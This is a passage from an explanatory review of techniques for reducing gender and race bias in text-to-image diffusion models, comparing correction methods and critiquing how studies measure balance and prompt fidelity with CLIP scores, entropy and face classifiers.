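To measure incoherence, Mansi and colleagues asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, whether each picture showed a nurse, a male nurse, a female nurse or none of these. The incoherence rate is the share of "none" answers. They compared CO-ALIGN with two methods that change only the text encoding (Debias-VL and a fine-tuning method) and two that change only the denoiser (Unified Concept Editing and Latent Directions). The other four methods all made the pictures more balanced but sharply increased the incoherence rate.

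CO-ALIGN produced the most balanced pictures, and the study reports that it produced 88% fewer incoherent ones than the unedited generator did. But elsewhere the study describes the two as similarly coherent, which doesn't fit a reduction that large. The chart of these results has no exact rates, so readers can't resolve the contradiction.

Any strong change to a trained network might damage its output, so the rise in incoherence doesn't prove that the two networks had become incompatible. CO-ALIGN's two stages provide better evidence. Its pictures were incoherent after the text encoder was changed, but showed the right subject again once the denoiser was also changed, so the edited embedding must still have contained the occupation. But these are only a few selected examples, and CO-ALIGN may change the text encoder more drastically than other methods.

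### How much does the second correction add?

If a generator needs both corrections, methods that make only one should be clearly less fair. Mansi and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 pictures for each of four occupations: nurse, doctor, firefighter and receptionist. They used the fairness discrepancy, which measures the distance from an even split between K groups:

$$FD=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\bar p_i-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

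where p̄ᵢ is the classifier's average probability for group i. The table also converts the gender scores into the approximate share of the more common gender.

| Method | Part changed | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.564 (90%) | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Denoiser | 0.412 (79%) | 0.579 | 0.207 |
| Latent Directions | Denoiser | 0.305 (72%) | 0.052 | 0.175 |
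| Fine-tuning | Text encoder | 0.050 (54%) | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | Denoiser | 0.046 (53%) | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| CO-ALIGN | Both | 0.032 (52%) | 0.054 | 0.043 |

For gender, CO-ALIGN is only about one percentage point closer to an even split than DiffLens, which changes only the denoiser. CO-ALIGN scores 0.032 and DiffLens 0.046, but the difference could be due to chance, because even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.025 with 500 pictures per occupation. For age, DiffLens did slightly better.

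DiffLens also didn't reduce picture quality. Its FID on the gender test was 112.8, compared with 120.1 for the unedited generator and 98.9 for CO-ALIGN (lower is better). However, DiffLens, the strongest competitor on gender, is missing from the incoherence chart.

The case for CO-ALIGN is much stronger for race, where no other method came close. But its advantage there could come from better training rather than from combining two corrections. Results for CO-ALIGN's text-encoder stage alone would help separate these explanations, but the table doesn't include them.

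*LightFair* tests this more directly by combining its text encoder with denoisers that other methods had corrected. With the encoder alone, the gap between the shares of men and women was 0.30. Using a denoiser from Unified Concept Editing left the gap almost unchanged at 0.31, but using one from the fine-tuning method reduced it to 0.23 and made the pictures fit their prompts slightly better. Correcting both networks can therefore help if each correction works by itself. The two corrections came from separate projects, so they didn't need the joint alignment that Mansi and colleagues consider necessary.

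### Associations that survive a projection

Removing the gender direction from a prompt embedding may leave other information about gender in it, even if the denoiser can still interpret the embedding. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that after such a correction to word embeddings, words that had leaned towards the same gender were still close together, and a classifier could often tell which gender that had been.

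The same can happen with a prompt. Suppose an embedding has one number for gender and another for "pink", and the denoiser draws a woman with the probability

$$P(\text{woman})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\text{gender}+\text{pink})}}$$

When the prompt embedding has a value of 0.5 for gender and 1 for pink, 95% of the pictures show a woman. Setting the gender value to zero lowers this only to 88%, because the denoiser has learned that people in pink are usually women. Setting the pink value to zero as well would make the pictures more balanced by gender, but the hat would no longer be pink.

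In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen studied this problem with prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". They compared the CLIP embeddings of individual words with average embeddings for pictures of men and of women. "Pink" was close to the women's average, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to the men's.

The researchers then made selected token vectors in the prompt orthogonal to the vector for "woman", which removes their component in that direction. Doing this for "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone did not clearly change the gender of the person in the picture. Changing both tokens of "an assistant", or all three of "a pink hat", produced someone who looked male. Changing all five tokens produced a picture of a hat but no person.

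The single-word edits probably failed partly because the text encoder mixes information between words. The vector for "hat" can contain some of "pink" and "assistant", so removing information from one word's vector can leave it in others. The person probably disappeared because the direction for "woman" also represents a human being. Similarly, Sambandham and Schön suspect that their gender vectors share a component for "human subject". These are individual pictures, though, and don't show how often either failure occurs.

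### Do corrections fail when a prompt adds detail?

Li and colleagues tested several corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 36 professions with 200 pictures each, with and without added objects and colours. Of the existing methods, only FairQueue works on the prompt, using learned tokens. Latent Directions and Balancing Act work inside the denoiser. In the table, a gender skew of 0 means an even split, and prompt fit is a vision-language model's score for how well the picture matches the prompt.

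| Method | Skew, plain prompts | Skew, added details | Prompt fit, plain prompts | Prompt fit, added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Latent Directions | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Balancing Act | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Context Bias Control | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The averages don't support the researchers' explanation that the added details made the existing methods fail. Latent Directions and Balancing Act barely reduced the skew on plain prompts either, and FairQueue's pictures fitted the plain prompts even worse than the detailed ones. The details did matter for some occupations. Adding them raised the skew for CEOs from 0.04 to 0.61 with Balancing Act, and for mechanics from 0.09 to 0.42 with Latent Directions.

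Li and colleagues' own method, Context Bias Control, removes the gender component from the detail words and then checks at every denoising step which gender the unfinished picture resembles. If the picture leans towards one gender, the method adds some of the other gender's component back to the prompt embedding. This kept the skew at 0.04, and the pictures fit their prompts almost as well as the unedited generator's did. Unlike a fixed projection, a correction that responds to the picture can counteract associations that no one identified in advance.

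Adding details to the prompt also changes the skew in unedited generators. Adding "wearing a scarf" raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while adding "carrying a briefcase" made secretaries more balanced. A green hat increased the skew for several office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards. A correction of fixed strength will therefore be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

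### Jobs in unexpected places

Changing the setting in a prompt, by contrast, often changes very little. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings, such as a doctor examining a patient or exercising in a park. The study generated 66,240 pictures with four unedited generators: FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. A vision-language model then labelled the people, clothes, objects and scenes in the pictures.

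Across all settings, each generator drew nurses as women in 99% of pictures and mechanics as men in 94–100%. Rewording the prompts rarely changed the labels statistically significantly, but most labels were so rare that the test could easily have missed a change.

Kolli and colleagues also measured how strongly the pictures concentrated on a few labels, on a scale from 0 (all labels equally common) to 1 (only one label). When they pooled all occupations, this value rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When they averaged the values for individual occupations, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings thus make different occupations look more alike, but they don't strengthen each occupation's own stereotype.

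These findings are compatible with the effect of scarves and hats. An occupation that already yields 99% women can hardly become more skewed, while images of assistants are less one-sided, so a small detail can shift the gender ratio. Clothes and colours may also be more closely associated with gender than places are. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with edited embeddings, so it isn't clear whether a correction that works for "a photo of a nurse" would also work for "a photo of a nurse in a park".

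### One change for everyone in the picture

Methods that edit the pooled embedding also have trouble with prompts for several people. FLUX.1 uses this embedding to scale and shift values across the whole picture, so adding a "female" vector to it affects every person. Sambandham and Schön acknowledge that their method could make "a team of doctors" all women or all men. It also can't make one of two people a man and the other a woman.

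Average results can hide the problem of everyone in a picture changing together. Suppose a generator draws 100 teams of five doctors, and the program adds "female" for half of the pictures and "male" for the other half. If everyone in a picture changes together, half of all the doctors are women, but none of the teams is mixed. If each doctor's gender were independent, with equal odds of a man or a woman, about 94 of the 100 teams would include both. Sambandham and Schön didn't test group prompts, so they don't report how often this happens.

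*LightFair* tested prompts for two and three people, such as "Photo portrait of two doctors, two people". The table shows the paper's scores converted into the average share of the more common gender.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, before → after | Stable Diffusion 2.1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% → 65% | 93% → 67% |
| Two people | 68% → 57% | 83% → 77% |
| Three people | 73% → 65% | 85% → 81% |

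On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the correction that removed most of the skew from portraits of one person made little difference to pairs and groups. For two people, the gap between the shares of men and women fell only from 0.65 to 0.54.

The correction probably doesn't fully carry over to "two doctors" because the researchers trained the encoder on single-person portraits. The pooled embedding can't be the reason, because these versions of Stable Diffusion read a separate vector for each token. The scores don't show how many pictures contained both men and women.

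The correction was also weaker on 30 free-form prompts from a collection of image captions, such as "A taxi driver reads a newspaper while waiting for customers". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap fell only from 0.61 to 0.48, and the reported spread around both averages was about 0.25, roughly twice the improvement. Some captions mention a second person whose gender is clear, such as "an old man in a wheelchair" next to a nurse, which makes the count harder to interpret.

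If a generator reads a separate vector for each token, a program could in principle edit each person in a prompt differently. For "a doctor and a nurse", it could push the vector for "doctor" towards "female" and the one for "nurse" towards "male". But the pink-hat experiment suggests that neighbouring words would still carry some of the original associations. Sambandham and Schön propose combining their vectors with control over which parts of the picture they affect, but haven't tested this.

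### An unedited copy of the prompt

FLUX.1-dev receives the prompt through both CLIP and T5. Sambandham and Schön edited only the CLIP embedding, and the gender vector still produced almost even splits for three of the four professions, although the unedited T5 sequence could have cancelled the correction.

The edit probably worked because the prompt given to T5 didn't contradict it. "A photo portrait of a nurse" names no gender, so the generator can combine the nurse from T5's embedding with "male" from the edited CLIP embedding. T5's embedding may also be biased towards women, but the CLIP edit only has to outweigh that bias. In the earlier example with two numbers, T5's bias would add to the constant 0.35, which the edit can't remove but can outweigh if it is strong enough.

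This also explains why making the CLIP embedding neutral is less effective. It removes CLIP's bias but leaves T5 and the denoiser unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which also uses T5, Debias-VL reduced the share of the more common gender among mechanics from 100% to only about 93%, while the gender vector produced an almost even split.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the random push to the CLIP embedding can change one attribute and largely fail on another in the same pictures. With vectors that combined gender and race, the flight attendants' race varied widely (an entropy of 0.94 out of 1), but about 88% of them still had the same gender. The failure may come from the unedited T5 sequence or from the denoiser's own bias. Editing both encoders for the same prompts would help separate the two explanations.

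Long prompts could be harder to correct, because CLIP seems to matter less for them in FLUX.1, as Starodubcev and colleagues' removal experiment suggested. Sambandham and Schön tested their correction only on short portrait prompts. If a long prompt mentions "his beard", T5's embedding will clearly indicate a man, and an edit towards "female" would have to counteract that.

### Are edits inside the denoiser better?

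A correction inside the denoiser can act after the generator has combined everything it knows about the prompt. An early example is TIME, which Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It takes a neutral prompt, such as "a CEO", and a more specific one, such as "a female CEO". It then changes the matrices with which the cross-attention layers read the text, so that they treat the first prompt more like the second. For each matrix W, it finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

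$$\sum_i\|W'c_i-Wc_i^*\|^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|^2$$

where cᵢ is a token's vector in the neutral prompt and cᵢ* is the same token's vector in the specific one. A small λ allows a strong edit, and a large λ keeps the matrix close to the original. A formula gives the solution directly, so the edit takes about 0.4 seconds and changes only 2.2% of the generator's parameters.

TIME edits layers of the denoiser, but its effect can be similar to that of an embedding edit. If λ is close to zero, the edited layers respond to "CEO" almost as they would to the vector from "a female CEO", so giving that vector to an unedited denoiser would have nearly the same effect.

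The important difference is that Orgad and colleagues choose the strength, λ, by generating pictures for each profession and adjusting λ until about half show women. This accounts for the denoiser's own bias, while using a neutral embedding does not. A program could choose the strength of an embedding edit in the same way.

Across 35 professions, TIME reduced the average share of the more common gender from about 79% to 64% on new prompts such as "A CEO laughing". The share of women rose from 2% to 50% for farmers and from 4% to 35% for CEOs. For teachers, it fell from 85% to 35%, so most of the teachers were now men. Adding a random gender word to the prompt worked better on average, reducing the more common gender's share to 57%.

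Editing all the professions at once was much less effective: the majority gender made up 74% of the images on average. One reason is that the professions share the same matrices. Making software developers more often female, for example, also raised the share of women among CEOs. An edit to the finished embedding can avoid this because it applies only to the current prompt.

However, the effect of a TIME edit can vary sensibly with context. After an edit for "physician", the generator also produced a better gender balance for "surgeon" and "neurologist", but it still produced only women for "a pregnant doctor". Adding a random gender word to that prompt would sometimes turn it into a prompt for a pregnant man.

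Unified Concept Editing extends TIME to many edits at once, but it has done poorly on gender in later tests. In *LightFair*'s comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the majority gender's average share of images from 87% to 89%, while TIME lowered it to 83%. Balancing Act, which guides the denoising process towards a chosen mix of people, lowered it to 71%. *LightFair*'s retrained text encoder lowered it to 65%, although its developers ran the test themselves. In Mansi and colleagues' comparison, the share was 53% with DiffLens, which changes only the denoiser, and 54% with the fine-tuned text encoder, so changing one component is not clearly better for gender than changing the other.

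Edits inside the denoiser can also leave associations behind. Mansi and colleagues cite research on BiasMap and entanglement-free attention, two methods that intervene in the denoiser during generation. They summarize this research as showing that many earlier denoiser corrections balanced the number of men and women without separating occupation from gender in the cross-attention layers.

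## How is a correction judged, and can the scores be trusted?

Researchers usually judge a correction for demographic bias by checking whether the people in the pictures are more evenly mixed and whether the pictures still show what the prompt asked for. They use software for both checks, and in many studies that software includes CLIP. The results therefore depend on the choice of score, on errors in labelling the people, and sometimes on the same biases that the correction was meant to remove.

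### One split, several scores

Suppose a generator draws 70 men and 30 women for "a doctor". Sambandham and Schön measure balance with Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log_N p_i$$

where N is the number of groups and pᵢ is the share of group i. For this split, the entropy is 0.88. *LightFair* reports the gap between the shares, which is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Korada, Lolla and Biswas, in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use the fairness discrepancy introduced earlier, which gives √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. The total variation distance from an even split is 0.20.

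| Split | Entropy | Gap | Fairness discrepancy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Entropy makes moderate skews look small. If a correction changes a 90/10 split to 70/30, entropy rises more than three-quarters of the way to a perfect score, but the gap only halves. The two measures can also disagree when averaged across occupations. Two occupations split 50/50 and 90/10 have the same average gap as two that are both split 70/30, but their average entropy is 0.73 instead of 0.88.

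The fairness discrepancy also depends on the number of groups. If everyone in the pictures belongs to one group, it is 0.71 when the measure counts two groups and 0.87 when it counts four, so a score for gender isn't comparable with one for race.

Two studies that use the same measure may still calculate it differently. With two groups, the fairness discrepancy should equal the gap divided by √2. For gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5, *LightFair* reports a gap of 0.73, so the discrepancy should be 0.52, but the paper gives 0.45. This may be because the gap counts labels while the discrepancy averages the classifier's probabilities. A face classified as male with 90% probability would then add 1 to the men's total for the gap but only 0.9 for the discrepancy.

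*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) defines "FD" in two ways. In the main text it measures how uneven the mix of people is, and in the supplement it is a "Feature Distance" between the corrected and original pictures. The published scores must follow the first definition, because unedited Stable Diffusion scores 0.54. Under the second definition it would score zero, since its pictures would be compared with themselves.

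### How much improvement is enough?

Most studies don't set a threshold for fairness. Smith and colleagues found that researchers commonly measure the distance from an ideal, such as an even split, without deciding in advance how much deviation is acceptable. Researchers can then claim that any reduction in the gap achieves fairness. Smith and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance beforehand and accounting for chance and labelling errors when testing whether a generator meets it.

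Some studies estimate how much chance affects the scores. Fu and colleagues repeated their measurements with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise, and found that the scores varied much less between seeds than between methods. But repeating the measurements with new seeds doesn't reveal errors that recur in every run, such as a classifier often mistaking one group for another.

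The choice of prompts can also change which generator looks fairest. According to *HoloFair* (2026), SDXL would rank as the fairest of the tested models on neutral prompts alone, but its diversity collapsed with prompts designed to trigger bias. The study therefore combines its scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a single bad result more than an ordinary average does. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

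### How CLIPScore rewards stereotypes

Many studies use CLIPScore or a variant of it to check whether a corrected picture still fits the prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues tested whether this score treats men and women equally. They collected pictures of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored each one against the prompts "doctor" and "nurse". The table shows the average scores for men and women, and the scores two hypothetical generators would get if their pictures scored like these.

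| Prompt | Men | Women | Half men, half women | Only the stereotypical gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| Average of both | – | – | 0.796 | 0.817 |

Pictures of men scored 0.02 higher than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". The pictures were the same for both prompts, so better photographs of one gender can't explain why the gap reversed.

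If a generator draws men with probability p, its average score is

$$S(p)=p\,s_{\text{men}}+(1-p)\,s_{\text{women}}$$

This is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. Even if the two scores differ only slightly, the generator with the best average draws only men or only women.

The study reports that a stereotyped generator scores more than 5% higher than a balanced one, but its figures give about 2.5%. The difference is 5.2% only when the stereotyped generator is compared with one that reverses the stereotype and draws only female doctors and male nurses. These percentages also depend on the scale of the scores, which the researchers probably changed, since scores near 0.8 are far higher than typical CLIP similarities between pictures and texts.

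An advantage of a few per cent still matters because corrections often differ by no more than that. In *LightFair*'s comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ITI-GEN made the pictures much more balanced, but its CLIP score was 3% lower than the unedited generator's (28.36 against 29.31). The score alone can't show whether ITI-GEN's pictures fit their prompts less well or whether CLIP scored them lower for showing fewer stereotypical people.

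CLIP's bias also affects measurements of whether a generator draws every group equally well. *LightFair* compares the CLIP scores of each group's pictures and treats a difference as unequal quality. But CLIP could give different scores to equally convincing pictures of male and female nurses. *LightFair* also trains its text encoder to make these scores equal, so it may be changing the generator to compensate for an error in the scores.

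### What would a fair score require?

Kuchlous and colleagues adapt a condition called multiaccuracy from earlier research on fair prediction. A score meets this condition if its average error is at most α for every group, such as male doctors and female doctors. If both groups fit the prompt equally well, their average scores can then differ by at most 2α. If α is small, a generator's score therefore barely depends on how many men it draws. Assuming equal fit, CLIP's average error for at least one gender must be 0.01 or more with the prompt "doctor" and 0.03 or more with "nurse".

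The assumption may not hold. For example, if the pictures on Google Images show more female nurses in typical uniforms, some of the difference would reflect a better fit. Human ratings of the same pictures would help settle this, but the study has none.

The researchers also try to detect the problem from the text embeddings alone. In CLIP, "firefighter" has a cosine similarity of 0.971 with "male firefighter" and 0.919 with "female firefighter". They prove that for a fair score, these two similarities can differ by at most 4α + 2ε, where ε is the largest distance between a picture's embedding and that of the matching text.

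This limit is too loose to be useful for actual CLIP embeddings. A picture and its caption with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are about 1.18 apart, so 2ε alone is more than 2, the largest possible difference between two cosine similarities. The test with real pictures is much better evidence of bias in the score.

### Comparing each picture with the right group

As a remedy, Kuchlous and colleagues propose comparing each picture with prompts that name the attribute and keeping the highest score:

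$$s(b,i)=\max_{\ell}\; s(a_\ell+b,\,i)$$

Here i is the picture, b is the neutral prompt and each a is an attribute. To give an example with invented numbers, a picture of a male nurse might score 0.84 for "male nurse" and 0.76 for "female nurse", while a picture of a female nurse scores 0.77 and 0.85. The program takes the higher score for each picture, so the two count as 0.84 and 0.85, even if the woman's picture is much closer to the plain word "nurse".

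In the researchers' test, this score stayed roughly constant for both occupations as they changed the proportion of men. A second proposed score, which averages the pictures' embeddings before comparing them with the prompt, was about as biased as the ordinary score.

The remedy doesn't guarantee equal treatment. CLIP might match women with "female doctor" more closely than men with "male doctor", so the scores would still be biased. Someone also has to choose the attributes, and if the list contains only genders, the score can still favour young nurses over old ones. Results aren't comparable with ordinary CLIPScores, because keeping the highest of several values changes the scale. A test on two medical occupations also doesn't show whether the remedy works for mechanics or CEOs.

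### A fidelity score without CLIP

Sambandham and Schön avoid CLIPScore for a different reason. Their correction changes the CLIP embedding of the prompt, so using CLIP to judge the result would be circular. Their Concept Coherence Score instead uses three models that answer questions about pictures: BLIP, GIT and ViLT. Each model receives the question "Is the person in this image a nurse?" and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The score is the average probability of "yes".

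None of the three models uses the generators' text encoder, so the scoring isn't directly circular, but it may still be biased. Even without CLIP, a model could have learned from captioned pictures that nurses are usually women, which would make it less likely to answer "yes" for a man.

The researchers tested the score on one profession, carpenter, using 30 real photographs, 30 generated pictures of carpenters and 30 unrelated pictures. The median score was above 0.45 for both sets of carpenter pictures, while the unrelated pictures scored below 0.25. This is an easy test because the unrelated pictures look nothing like carpenters. Pictures of plumbers or electricians would have shown whether the score distinguishes similar jobs, and comparing male with female carpenters would have tested it for gender bias.

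Some indirect evidence suggests that such a bias is small for nurses. In FLUX.1-dev, the score for nurses was 0.57 both before and after the correction, although the corrected pictures showed a much more even mix of men and women. The slight fall for mechanics mentioned earlier could mean that some pictures no longer showed a mechanic, or that the models were less likely to recognise a woman as one.

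### Who is in the picture?

Balance scores also depend on how well a classifier labels the people in the images. Sambandham and Schön compared three classifiers on portraits that FLUX generated for 12 combinations of gender and race, treating the gender and race in the prompt as the correct labels.

| Classifier | Gender correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 84.8% |
| DeepFace | 95.7% | 88.4% |
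| FairFace | 100% | 92.8% |

The study used FairFace, a classifier trained on photographs of real faces. FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern people as Indian, so the study excluded those two groups. Its results for race therefore cover only white, Black, Asian and Indian people. If a corrected generator draws Hispanic people, FairFace may count some of them as Indian, and the measured racial mix may then differ from what a viewer would see.

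A classifier's errors can hide a skew or create one. DeepFace correctly identified 98.8% of one gender and, by implication, only about 92.6% of the other, so it would report an even split as about 53 to 47. That error is small compared with a 90 to 10 split, but it's enough to change which of two good corrections ranks higher.

High accuracy on such portraits may not carry over to other pictures, because FLUX had received an explicit instruction about gender and race and may have produced especially typical faces. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace's accuracy averaged over the groups was only 80.5%, and the study's own combination of models reached 76.7%.

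Pictures of several people need a separate check, because the classifier has to label smaller faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used 1,832 faces from groups of two to four people. Each prompt requested the same race and gender for the whole group, such as "a group of three Black women", so every face had a known intended label. FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace agreed closely on race, although they could all be making the same mistakes.

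Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the largest skews. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) argues that FairFace would have to misclassify a large proportion of non-white faces as white to produce the disparities in the paper's results. The paper's check on generated faces found almost no confusion between Asian and white people. For less clearly defined traits, error rates can differ greatly between groups. The paper's attractiveness classifiers misclassified 23% of female faces but only 9% of male ones.

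A more basic problem is that a generated person, unlike a real one, has no actual gender or race to check a classifier's label against. The classifier can only judge by appearance, and Kuchlous and colleagues warn that this can reinforce stereotypes about what members of a group look like. A generator could score well by drawing every woman with long hair and make-up, because such pictures are easy to classify.

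Most of the studies discussed here also use only two genders. Sambandham and Schön say they know of no suitable datasets or classifiers for non-binary people. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* describes its labels as estimates of perceived attributes and notes that it doesn't measure Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people. A generator could get a perfect score on such a test without ever drawing anyone from the groups it leaves out.

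Kuchlous and colleagues' definition of balance, described earlier, needs no classifier, but it relies on the generator's representation of men and women, which may be just as stereotyped.

### When CLIP steers the correction

Some methods use CLIP to correct the bias as well as to measure the result. Kim and colleagues first generate a quick preview for each random seed and have CLIP rank the previews by how male or female the people look. Half of the final pictures then get the target "male" and the other half "female". During denoising, the program repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like and adjusts the prompt embedding to reduce

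$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}+\lambda_2\big(1-\cos(I,T)\big)+\gamma\,\|\Delta e\|^2$$

For a male target, the first term is low when CLIP scores the estimated picture I as closer to "a male person" than to "a female person". For a female target, the comparison is reversed. The second term rewards similarity between I and the neutral prompt T, and the third limits the change Δe to the embedding. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and γ set how much each term counts.

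This method reduced the gap between men and women in Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26, compared with 0.33 for *LightFair*. The method also made generation almost 12 times slower, at 37 seconds per picture instead of 3. The improvement in balance is fairly credible, because FairFace assigned the final labels, which could have differed from CLIP's.

The evidence on prompt fit is weaker. Adding the second term raised the CLIP score from 28.68 to 30.13, but that term rewards nearly the same similarity that the score measures. The term may also work against the correction. If CLIP rates women a better match for "nurse", as in Kuchlous and colleagues' test, the second term pushes a picture whose target is "male" back towards a woman.

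Kim and colleagues also tested a differently worded prompt, but may have used the wrong baseline. Their figures for unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 in that test are identical to the ones they report elsewhere for version 1.5.

Korada and colleagues use CLIP without naming any attribute. They generate 2,000 pictures and train a small network to translate the denoiser's internal values into CLIP's image space. They then sort the translated values into clusters and steer new pictures towards an even spread across them. With two clusters, which matched gender well, the fairness discrepancy for faces fell from 0.317 to 0.009. With more clusters, some clusters contained people of different races, so an even spread across clusters didn't mean an even racial mix.

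### What mix should a generator aim for?

When Korada and colleagues also applied their method to the prompt "a fantasy creature", the share of humanoid creatures rose from 30% to 40%. It isn't obvious why that would be an improvement. The same question applies to pictures of people, and Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend the target they choose.

An even split is the simplest option. Sambandham and Schön choose it because deciding on the right mix for each profession would be subjective. An even split also avoids presenting one group as the normal holder of a job. But equal numbers don't guarantee equal treatment, because a generator could draw as many female doctors as male ones and still draw the women less accurately.

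Labour statistics are a better target for someone who wants to show a workforce as it is. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is, so a generator that exaggerates a majority could mislead its users. An even split could also mislead them, by understating the majority. However, statistics differ between countries and change over time, and matching them reproduces any inequality they reflect.

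The choice can decide whether a correction counts as a success. In the earlier example of a country where 85% of engineers are men, a correction that lowers men's share of the engineers pictured from 90% to 60% brings the output much closer to an even split but moves it from 5 to 25 percentage points away from the official figure. A publisher might want the official mix for a textbook on the labour market and an even one for a careers poster.

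For some prompts, history determines who should appear, and neither target is suitable. In 2024, Google's Gemini became the best-known case of overcorrection. Kuchlous and colleagues describe it as an attempt to impose diversity on prompts where this was historically inaccurate or inappropriate. They cite it as a warning about their own remedy, which also requires someone to decide which attributes suit a prompt.

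Any method that assigns genders at random can make the same mistake. Fu and colleagues, for example, got female popes when they named groups in the prompt. A set of popes that is half female would get a perfect entropy score of 1, even though it is wrong. A test can detect overcorrection only if it includes prompts for which a mixed result is wrong.
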